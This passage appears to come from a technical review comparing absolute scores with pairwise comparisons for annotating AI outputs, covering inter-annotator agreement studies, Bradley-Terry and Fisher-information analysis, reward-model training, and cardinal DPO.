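The order of the tasks may also have made the comparisons more consistent. Scoring always came first, so the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Every expert also picked the painting labelled A more often than B, in 53% to 70% of judgements. If all five experts saw each pair in the same order, this shared preference for A would make them agree more.

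Comparisons helped most with the vaguest qualities. On a variant of Kendall's W, the average gap between comparisons and scores was 0.28 for overall quality and 0.26 for artistic conception, but 0.21 for composition, 0.19 for brush technique and 0.18 for colour. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comparing matters more when the written description of the grades leaves more room for interpretation. This is plausible, but five qualities are too few to establish it.

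### Putting a ranking back on a scale

Zhao and colleagues got a better ranking from comparisons, but they couldn't use comparisons alone to determine whether a painting deserved a 4 or whether the best landscape was as good as the best figure painting. For that, they used the scores that the experts agreed on most.

For each category and quality, they looked for two paintings near each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 to use as anchors, choosing those on which the five experts differed least. Each anchor got a target Elo rating, with 400 points between neighbouring scores. The program went through all the comparisons many times, updating the Elo ratings, and after each pass it moved every anchor 15% of the way back to its target. For example, if an anchor's target is 1,900 and the comparisons have left it at 1,800, the program moves it to 1,815. Over later passes, the ratings of paintings near it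 in the ranking move in the same direction, because they are updated from comparisons with the anchor.

A final formula converts the Elo rating q into a score between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × q + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, and Zhao and colleagues chose a and b to fit the anchors from all 15 combinations at once. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two methods' scores differed by 0.16 points on average. Without anchors, they differed by 0.28 points, but the two methods ranked the paintings in almost exactly the same order, so the anchors affected the scores much more than the ranking.

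This took only three to six scored anchors for every 50 paintings. But the experts had to score all the paintings before Zhao and colleagues could tell where the scores agreed, and the resulting scale is only as meaningful as that agreement.

### Translations and captions

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller advantage. Professional translators judged 377 Chinese–English passages and 104 English–German ones, with ten translations of each arranged in five pairs. For each passage, the same three translators used three methods. In the first, they marked the type and severity of each error in a single translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said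 whether one was better, one was much better, or the two were about the same.

Song and colleagues reduced every result to "A is better", "B is better" or a tie, and then calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, picking the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

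Agreement was low throughout, and picking the better translation raised it by no more than 0.02. Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side method made the translators agree significantly more. The translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so their experience or other projects may have affected the results. The Chinese–English figures exclude one unusual annotator, which leaves only 220 passages.

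The largest gain came from marking errors side by side, which still produces a separate score for each translation. This suggests that seeing both outputs may help more than choosing between them. When both translations contained the same error, Chinese–English annotators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. A developer who wants scores can get some of the benefit of comparing by showing the outputs together.

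Simple comparisons, however, took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors one translation at a time, while marking errors side by side took about 20% more. Both methods also produced more ties than separate marking, 19% and 16% against about 7%. Song and colleagues think that separate marking sometimes creates a difference where there is none, because an annotator notices an error in one translation and misses the same error in the other.

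Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most striking agreement in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, but from only eight people. Each person answered ten questions of three kinds. They scored how well a caption fits its image from 1 to 5, chose the better match from two images with their captions, and chose the better of two captions for one image. Minni and colleagues converted each person's scores into choices and dropped the ties. On average, two people's converted scores agreed 85% of the time (kappa 0.69), their choices between different images 95% of the time (kappa 0.85), and their choices between captions for one image 90% of the time (kappa 0.78).

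The 95% is not a fair comparison because those pairs were far apart in quality, by 2.57 points on average according to earlier ratings, so most of the choices were easy. The figure also comes from only eight people answering ten questions each. Seven of them agreed on every question, and the eighth disagreed with them on two. The captions for one image allow a fairer comparison, with an average gap of 1.16 points, against 1.39 for all possible pairs of the scored items. But even there, no two captions were closer than 0.4 points, while eight of the 45 pairs of scored items were. Dropping the ties would have removed some of these close pairs, but not all. Comparisons also saved little time, taking about 9.5 seconds each, against 10.2 for a score. Minni and colleagues point out that people had to read twice as much to compare.

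### Do the results apply to long chatbot answers?

The items in most of these tasks are quicker to take in than a chatbot's answer. A person can see two circles or paintings at once, but has to read two long answers in turn and remember the first while judging the second. Song and colleagues found the highest side-by-side agreement on the shortest passages and suspect that longer ones overload the annotator. Their passages averaged 32 English words for one language pair and 72 for the other, and many chatbot answers are several times as long. If length has the same effect on judgments of chatbot answers, comparing may lose some of its advantage, although long answers are also hard to score.

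The advantage of comparisons also depends on what people are judging. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the gap was widest for distances, which people had to estimate in a unit they may seldom use. It was only two points for taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's writing. The painting results suggest a larger advantage for judging chatbots, since comparisons helped more with vague qualities, and "helpfulness" is about as vague as "overall quality". But the painting experts shared a training and a tradition of criticism, while people who rate chatbots may want different things from an answer.

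Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence from chatbot answers. Their annotators scored two answers and then compared them on a scale with six degrees of preference and no ties. The raw comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.49. After they kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair and removed contested and undecided pairs, kappa was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness scores. But this filtering removes disagreement by design, and removing undecided pairs has no equivalent for scores, so the higher kappa doesn't show that comparisons are more consistent.

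Wang and colleagues also found that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This suggests that comparisons pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. But some of that consistency could be due to chance. If three annotators choose at random which answer is "slightly better", all three will agree a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar annotations, and when five annotators choose at random in this way, at least three always agree.

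Comparisons of chatbot answers also often change when the same person repeats them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

For long answers, comparisons most likely bring a small gain per judgement, closer to the translators' 0.02 than to the gap for city distances. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Chatbot answers seldom have a known correct ranking, but a developer can have the same annotators score and compare a sample of pairs, convert the scores into choices, and check whether the annotators agree more on those choices or on their direct comparisons.

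## How much does one comparison tell compared with one score?

A comparison with no tie option has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers and can carry up to 6.7 bits. If annotators made no errors, a developer would learn far more from one score than from one comparison.

Errors reduce the information in both scores and comparisons. If the noise in a score is as large as the real variation between outputs, and both follow a normal curve, the score carries only half a bit, however fine the scale. A comparison carries about 0.19 bits if annotators pick the wrong output a quarter of the time, and 0.67 bits if they do so 6% of the time. A comparison can therefore carry more information than a noisy score, despite being less detailed, if annotators are accurate enough.

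### Equal numbers of scores and comparisons

Shah and colleagues followed their experiments with a theorem about this trade-off. Suppose annotators make n judgements about d items, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of σ_c for a score and σ_o for a comparison. The theorem gives the error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case, when the true qualities are as inconvenient as they can be. With scores, each item gets n/d of them, and averaging leaves an expected squared error per item of:

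error = dσ_c² / n

If 50 outputs get 1,000 scores in total and σ_c is 1 point, the squared error is 0.05, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.22 points.

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the theorem gives only a range:

0.0008κ · dσ_o² / n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) · dσ_o² / n

Here κ measures how lopsided the comparisons can get. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the best item the assumptions allow would beat the worst. κ is close to ¼ when all the items are nearly equal and falls towards zero as they spread apart, and the upper limit rises as κ falls. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because when one output wins all 50 of its comparisons with another, the record fits a large gap and an enormous one almost equally well.

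Both formulas include the number of items, d, and the number of judgements, n, as the ratio d/n, so once n is reasonably large, collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. That depends only on the two noise levels and the spread of the items. The small pilot that Shah and colleagues recommend can therefore be enough to choose a method, even for a large project.

The theorem alone seldom shows which method is better, because its lower and upper constants are so far apart. Even when κ is ¼, they are 0.0002 and 80. Comparisons are then certain to be better only if σ_c is more than about nine times σ_o, and scores only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. If the most lopsided pair would split 98 to 2, the upper constant is about 10,000, though the true value is probably far lower. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated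 such a case and found constants between 0 and 9, compared with exactly 1 for scores.

This follow-up also gives different error rates for some of the seven crowdsourced tasks. Workers who estimated distances between cities ordered them wrongly 20% of the time, instead of the 46% reported earlier, which cuts comparisons' lead over scores from 29 points to 3. On taglines, scores are 2 points ahead instead of 2 behind. Comparisons still lead on the other six tasks, but by 11 points at most. For distances, the older figure fits the pooled results better, since both papers report that the combined estimates of five workers put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order.

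### Information in a single pair

A calculation for two outputs, A and B, gives a more usable threshold. Fisher information measures how much we can learn from a judgement about Δ, the gap between their qualities. The information adds up over independent judgements, and one divided by the total is roughly the squared error of the best estimate of Δ. A hundred judgements with information 0.25 each give a total of 25, so the estimate will typically be off by 1/√25, or 0.2.

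For a comparison, suppose the chance that A wins is p = σ(Δ/s). This is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale s, and a larger s brings every comparison closer to a coin toss. If the gap grows slightly, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/s. But a single win or loss is partly chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). The information is the squared rate divided by the variance:

information in one comparison = p(1 − p) / s²

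For scores, take one score of each output and subtract. The difference has a variance of 2σ_c², so the information is 0.5/σ_c², whatever the gap. Two scores are two judgements, so the fair match is two comparisons:

| Gap between A and B | Chance that the better output wins | Information, two comparisons | Information, one score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50/s² | 0.50/σ_c² |
| 1s | 73% | 0.39/s² | 0.50/σ_c² |
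| 2s | 88% | 0.21/s² | 0.50/σ_c² |
| 3s | 95% | 0.09/s² | 0.50/σ_c² |
| 4s | 98% | 0.04/s² | 0.50/σ_c² |

When two outputs are equal in quality, one comparison tells a developer as much about the gap between them as one score if s equals σ_c. With the same noise but a gap of 3s, the developer needs about 5.5 times as many comparisons as scores to estimate the gap equally well. Comparisons are therefore more useful for placing outputs on a scale when the outputs are close in quality.

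If the goal is only to identify the better of two outputs, pairs that are far apart in quality need fewer comparisons. A single comparison picks the better output 95% of the time when the two are 3s apart. When they are 0.2s apart, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to be as reliable, although a wrong choice there also does little harm.

Annotators agree least on the most informative pairs. When each annotator is equally likely to choose either option, two annotators agree half the time and kappa is zero. A developer who selects pairs to raise agreement will get easy ones and learn little from each.

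Careless reading also reduces the information from a comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same formula, with 1/s standing for the annotator's attention. Halving attention doubles s and cuts the information from a close pair to a quarter, so four comparisons at half attention give as much information as one at full attention. Doubling σ_c likewise cuts the information from a score to a quarter.

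### Linking the outputs together

With more than two outputs, the comparisons have to connect them all. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 10 to the qualities of both A and B doesn't change any predicted choice, so no number of such comparisons can show whether A is better than C.

A connection isn't enough by itself, because errors build up along a chain. Suppose a developer has ten nearly equal outputs and can afford 90 comparisons. If annotators compare each output only with the next one in a line, the gap between the first and the last is the sum of nine estimated gaps, each with its own error. Other patterns do better on the same budget:

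| Pattern | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Typical error for the worst-linked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line | 9 | 10 | 1.9s |
| Two groups of five, with all pairs inside each group and one pair between them | 21 | about 4 | 1.3s |
| One output against each of the others | 9 | 10 | 0.9s |
| Every pair | 45 | 2 | 0.6s |

Shah and colleagues proved the general version in 2015. For a fixed number of comparisons among d outputs, the total squared error grows with d² if annotators compare every pair or compare one output with all the others. It grows at least as fast as d³ if the outputs form a line and annotators compare only neighbors, or if the outputs form two groups and only one pair links them. With ten times as many outputs, the error is about 100 times as large in the first two patterns and at least 1,000 times as large in the other two. Asking people to pick the best of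 several outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did with four, doesn't change how the error grows with d, apart from constant factors. In an experiment on three tasks, each with 140 workers split at random among five patterns, comparing every pair generally did best and the line did worst.

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 50 outputs make 1,225 pairs. When annotators can compare only a small fraction of the pairs, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a pattern in which each output is compared with only a few others but many comparisons connect any large group of outputs to the rest. Randomly choosing which others each output is compared with usually produces an expander.

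Tests with AI judges suggest that comparing only some of the pairs is enough to rank a set of items. Zhao and colleagues had a model judge all 1,225 pairs of paintings in each category, and the ranking from a random 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports a stable ranking of training documents from seven comparisons per document, which would be 175 comparisons for 50 documents. It used comparisons because the documents were similar in quality and their scores bunched together. People may need more comparisons than these models did if their choices are less consistent.

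In the example with ten outputs, ninety scores would give each output nine, with a typical error of 0.47σ_c for the gap between any two. Comparing every pair gives an error of 0.63s, so comparisons are more accurate only if s is below about three quarters of σ_c. This condition is stricter than for two outputs because only a tenth of the information in the scores, rather than half, is about the outputs' shared level, which doesn't help estimate the gap.

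If annotators compared two outputs by silently scoring both and picking the higher score, their choices would behave as if s were about 0.89σ_c, which is too high for a comparison to tell as much as a score. In Shah and colleagues' age-judging task, the error rates of 13% for comparing and 17% for scoring correspond to an s of about 0.74σ_c, almost exactly the break-even point. This conversion is rough because it treats all the pairs as equally far apart. It also leaves out leniency, which adds to σ_c when different people score different outputs and so favours comparisons.

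### Why reward models can learn from unconnected pairs

In datasets for reward models, annotators usually compare each answer only once, with one other answer to the same prompt, so the data consist of thousands of separate pairs with no comparisons linking them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. One comparison per answer is too little to estimate each answer's quality separately.

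A reward model avoids the problem by computing quality from an answer's features, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text. If accurate answers win on one prompt, the reward model will tend to score accurate answers higher on another. Sun and colleagues prove that such a model recovers the true rewards up to a constant, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth reward.

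Features also change which pairs are worth labelling. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) work out how much information each pair gives about a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The amount is p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the difference in features. Two copies of the same letter have a p of 50%, but comparing them reveals nothing because no feature differs. If all the hospital's pairs differ only in length, it can't learn how much its doctors value accuracy.

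Shen and colleagues recommend comparing answers that differ in content but have only a moderate gap in reward. With a single feature, a pair is most informative under their formula when the better answer wins about 92% of the time. It is then over seven times as informative as a pair with a 62% win rate. Near-equal pairs are best for measuring one gap, but they can be among the worst for training a reward model because their features may also be nearly equal.

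The developer doesn't know p before collecting the labels. Shen and colleagues estimate it with the current reward model, choose a batch of pairs, retrain the model and repeat. They compared eight rules for choosing pairs on two datasets, using language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design theory did best.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose the pairs before collecting any labels, which suits a project that sends one large batch to its annotators. Generating text is cheap compared with labelling it, so they have the model write many answers to each prompt and then select the pairs that should most improve a model trained with DPO. On film reviews and assistant dialogues, their method made better use of a labelling budget than common selection rules.

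### Scores and comparisons as training data

In Wang and colleagues' test, training on scores gave 93.0 on RewardBench and training on comparisons gave 92.7. This near-tie could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 2,985 tasks.

Wang and colleagues got a better result by combining the formats. They trained a model to predict helpfulness scores, then trained it further on comparisons, weighting each one by the strength of the preference. This model reached 93.7, and extrapolating the change in its parameters a little further raised the result to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard at the time. The gain depended on the weighting, since the second stage lowered the result from 93.0 to 92.7 when it used the unweighted Bradley-Terry loss.

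The combined model used more annotation than either of the others, so its lead doesn't show that a developer with a fixed budget should collect both scores and comparisons. The two sets of labels also overlapped a great deal, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the stated preference. But they weren't interchangeable, since Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry models did worse when trained on comparisons computed from scores than on comparisons annotators made directly.

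Sun and colleagues question whether comparisons need the Bradley-Terry loss. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, even if its predicted probabilities are wrong. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won. They use the classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, as the reward.

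They tested this in over 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets of assistant dialogues. Another reward model supplied the labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, including at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but did worse when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. People often change their minds about chatbot answers, so the noisier conditions are probably more realistic. However, the simulated errors depended only on the gap in reward between the two answers, whereas people also make systematic errors, such as favouring the answer shown in a particular position.

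### Comparing answers to different prompts

Two answers from a model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators choose between them almost at random. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the answers' qualities have a standard deviation equal to the annotator's noise scale, only 67.5% of the labels will be correct. If the variance is ten times as large, 84.3% will be. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so Sun and colleagues propose comparing those too.

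In their simulations, comparisons across prompts produced clearly better reward models than comparisons within the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, and much smaller when they were the best and the worst. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that same-prompt pairs in ordinary datasets are also too close in quality. Comparisons across prompts would also determine the unknown constant for each prompt.

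People probably could not supply such labels as accurately as the simulated annotator, which already had one scale for all prompts and whose error rate depended only on the gap between the two answers. A person who has to say whether an answer about tax law is better than a poem must judge each against an imagined standard, which is also what makes absolute scores inconsistent. Choosing more varied answers to the same prompt should bring much of the benefit without this difficulty, but the developer then needs a way to estimate their quality before collecting labels.

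### Equal annotation cost

All these calculations measure the budget in judgements, but projects pay for time. If a comparison takes t times as long as a score, the same money buys fewer comparisons, and the break-even value of s is divided by √t. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 8.5 seconds on each comparison and just under 7 on each score, which lowers the break-even value for ten outputs from 0.75σ_c to about 0.66σ_c. With long chatbot answers, reading may take up most of the time, and a comparison requires reading two of them. If t approaches 2, the break-even value is about 0.53σ_c, so a comparison has to be much more accurate than silent scoring to be worth the extra time.

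The time difference varies by task. In Minni and colleagues' small test, the two formats took about equally long, but participants found choosing more natural and less ambiguous. *Comparative Separation* (2026) reports that when Islam and colleagues trained models to estimate how much work a software task requires, the models that learned from comparisons matched or beat those that learned from absolute estimates, with less annotation effort. Software developers struggle to give consistent absolute estimates, so the task favours comparisons.

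When reading takes most of an annotator's time, a project can collect both scores and comparisons. An annotator who has read two answers can score each and then pick the better one, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did, and the extra judgement takes little additional reading.

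## What do comparisons miss or distort?

When a project collects both scores and comparisons for the same answers, the two may differ on which answer is better. Bansal and colleagues measured how often this happens on 500 pairs of answers. They used people's scores to label each pair (first better, second better or equal), then checked those labels against the choices of other people who had compared the answers directly. The two differed on 59% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs in both ways, its scores and comparisons differed on 58%.

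These figures make the two formats sound almost unrelated, but most of the human conflicts involve a tie:

| Verdict from scores | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

On 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. Both methods picked a winner on 41.5% of the pairs. They picked opposite winners in about a third of those cases (14.2% of all pairs), compared with the half expected from coin tosses.

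Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this, since different people did the scoring and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to cause about as much conflict as changing the annotator. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one person's choices are less stable than a majority's, and that difference could hide a modest effect of the format.

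The conflicts were also concentrated among answers people saw as close in quality. Some arose because people applied different standards. In the Age of Empires example, the people comparing answers preferred the more detailed one, while the people scoring them did not. But Bansal and colleagues also describe a case where the denser answer got the higher score and the more accurate one won the comparison, so these examples don't show that either format consistently favours detail.

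Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether direct comparisons differ from comparisons derived from scores by more than chance. They used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived ones from six of Shah and colleagues' Mechanical Turk tasks, and measured how far each pair's win rate differed between the two sets. The overall difference was larger than nearly all of those produced by repeatedly shuffling responses between the sets at random (p = 0.003). The same test detected no change in European football teams' relative strength from one season to the next (p = 0.971).

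The test treats every response as independent, although each worker supplied about six, so the p-value may be too small. Even a real difference could come from errors in the scores rather than from people valuing different things when they score. Shah and colleagues had already found more errors in the scores, and extra errors push win rates towards 50% even if opinions stay the same.

### Testing a model in the format that trained it

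The format also affects which trained model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model, on 553 new prompts. Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of the time when picked at random, 39.2% when the score-trained reward model picked them and 45.1% when the comparison-trained one did.

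The comparison-trained model lost its lead when people scored the answers instead:

| Reward model | Gain over random picking, people comparing | Gain over random picking, people scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained in the same format. The comparison-trained model led by nearly six points when evaluated by comparisons, but the score-trained model led by only 0.7 points when evaluated by scores. That is about four of the 553 prompts and could easily be chance. However, the pattern appeared again when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, and when Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons before training. The second result suggests that the labels cause the pattern, not the loss.

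The 45.1% also isn't evidence that comparisons are better value for money. They cost $600, while the scores cost $150, partly because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, which were not used in training, so the two reward models learned from roughly equal numbers of labels.

A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may overestimate the improvement, because some of the gain may come from features that judges prefer only when they see two answers side by side.

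### Attractive but irrelevant features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for such features using four language models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion. In their first experiment, each prompt asked a question and set three formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, along with versions that sounded more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judges were told to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was always a tie. They gave both versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them, although the instructions allowed ties.

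The second experiment used ordinary chatbot questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing any facts or figures, even incorrect ones. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing answers and 9% when scoring them. The rates were similar for all three styles and for small and large judges.

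Not every switch is an error, because a more confident answer to an open question may be better. Scores may also be more stable simply because they are coarse. A judge that gives most answers the same score is unlikely to change their order when the tone changes, but will also miss real differences.

Coarseness explains only part of the problem. In another test, the judges had to choose between an answer that followed all the formatting rules and one that broke some of them. When the worse answer had an assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scores barely changed. This weakness can also distort a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

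*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI judges and found that the better format depends on the answers being judged. On 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked good but failed to follow the instruction, every judge agreed with the human labels more often when scoring than when comparing, by 2 to 16 percentage points. On ordinary chatbot answers, four of the five did better when comparing. GPT-4o matched people's preferences 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring. Comparing also hurt GPT-4o's accuracy the least on the deceptive pairs, so current models, which are far more capable, may be harder to mislead.

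Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. To address this, they had the model assess each answer separately in writing before comparing them. On the deceptive pairs, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 49% to 71% but barely improved GPT-4o's. On ordinary pairs, the results changed by about three points at most.

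Neither study tested people. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work on people's responses to assertive answers, and Jeong and colleagues cite psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by looking at only part of the information. It is therefore plausible that irrelevant features sway people more when they compare answers, but these studies don't establish it. There is some evidence against it for length, since the preferred and rejected answers in Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons were about equally long on average. As a precaution, a project can have annotators score each answer before choosing between them, as Wang and colleagues did, which resembles the remedy that worked for models.

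Comparisons can also form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scores can't do this, because numbers always have an order. Tripathi and colleagues found that when a Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C 10.8% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter version and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A reward model trained on such data gives each answer a single number, so it can't match every comparison in a cycle.

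### When a trivial win counts as much as a vital one

A plain comparison doesn't record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that this makes it impossible to reliably choose the best model from comparisons alone, however many there are. In its example, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 units overall.

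Their proof generalizes this example:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt, and the second model is better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers the first model overall, and the other prefers the second.
3. Both developers would label every comparison the same way, so their datasets are identical.
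4. A training method that uses only the comparisons must therefore give both developers the same model, and one of them gets the wrong one.

The unknown constant for each prompt is still harmless, but an unknown multiplier is not. If the rewards for all answers to a medical question were 10 times as large, the model should give up more quality on other prompts to get the medical answer right. If annotators made no errors, their comparisons would show the order of the answers to each prompt but not this multiplier.

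The argument matters only if a model can't give the best answer to every prompt at once. In practice, training does involve trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Because annotators make errors, the Bradley-Terry model can infer preference strength from how often each answer wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose an answer doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Suppose 99% of people prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and 99% prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The model gives both preferences the same gap of 4.6, and even unlimited data wouldn't change that. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, but this matters less because a reward model can pool similar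 pairs.

Absolute scores only partly solve the problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, fixing the medical error can add at most 6 points. If each improvement in style adds 1 point, seven of them outweigh the fix, although in the example it would take more than 500 to do so.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists often measure the strength of a preference by asking what someone would pay. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators say how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, using prompts and answers from two public sets of chatbot comparisons, and released them as CardinalPrefs. The annotators reported that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

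In one example with a high value, 6.34, the question was about common data structures. The better answer explained several, while the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably, but one was slightly more formal and informative.

To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace DPO's loss with a squared error. If w is the amount an annotator would pay to get answer A instead of B, then:

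loss = ( β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) − w )²

The first two terms are the implicit rewards from ordinary DPO. Training moves their difference toward w, whereas DPO keeps increasing it, though less and less strongly. In the earlier worked example, the difference was 0.5, and DPO gave the pair a weight of 0.38 however important the choice was. With the squared error, the push is proportional to w minus the current difference, so for the same difference it is 25 times as strong when w is 3 as when w is 0.6. If w is 0.1, training reduces the difference.

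Whitfill and Slocum call this method cardinal DPO and tested it in three ways. In the first experiment, annotators compared two sets of answers to the same three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, said what the improvement was worth, and then said which set they preferred overall. The experiment tested how well cardinal DPO and DPO predicted that overall choice from the judgements on individual prompts. Cardinal DPO put more weight on the preferred set in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%.

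The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Whitfill and Slocum count either choice as correct when the annotator had no preference, so the percentages imply that cardinal DPO alone was right in 32 cases and DPO alone in 4. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information. But the same annotators supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, and some may have reached their verdicts by adding up their own amounts.

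The second experiment used a reward model instead of annotators. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference in reward between two answers, while DPO received only the winner. Cardinal DPO's answers got about 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Since the labels contained no errors and the same reward model judged the result, this shows what perfect information about preference strength could achieve, not what people's estimates would.

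The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real annotations:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount people would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where a model judged the difference to be substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference was in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
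| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, Cardinal DPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on the pairs that people valued more. But both methods were barely better than chance at predicting which new answers people would prefer, so neither seems to have learned much from the data. The gain on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms but only about two points, and the benchmark measures overall wins, not whether the model avoids the worst errors.

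The annotators didn't actually pay, and people often overstate what they would pay when the money is imaginary. An annotator who doubles every amount does no harm, because multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change which model is best. Exaggeration matters if it varies by subject. For example, someone might name a very high price for a safer medical answer because naming a low one feels wrong.

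A rich annotator may also offer $10 for an improvement that a poor one would offer $1 for. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which has the same weaknesses as standardizing scores. For example, an annotator whose pairs include many dangerous errors will have a large standard deviation, and dividing by it makes each of those errors look less serious. Standardizing also assumes that all annotators care equally on average, which causes separate problems when their preference strengths are averaged.

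Even an accurate amount measures only how much better one answer is than the other. If both answers give dangerous advice, an annotator might pay almost nothing to replace one with the other, just as they might if both were excellent. Determining whether an answer is acceptable still requires some absolute scores, such as the ones Zhao and colleagues used to anchor their rankings.

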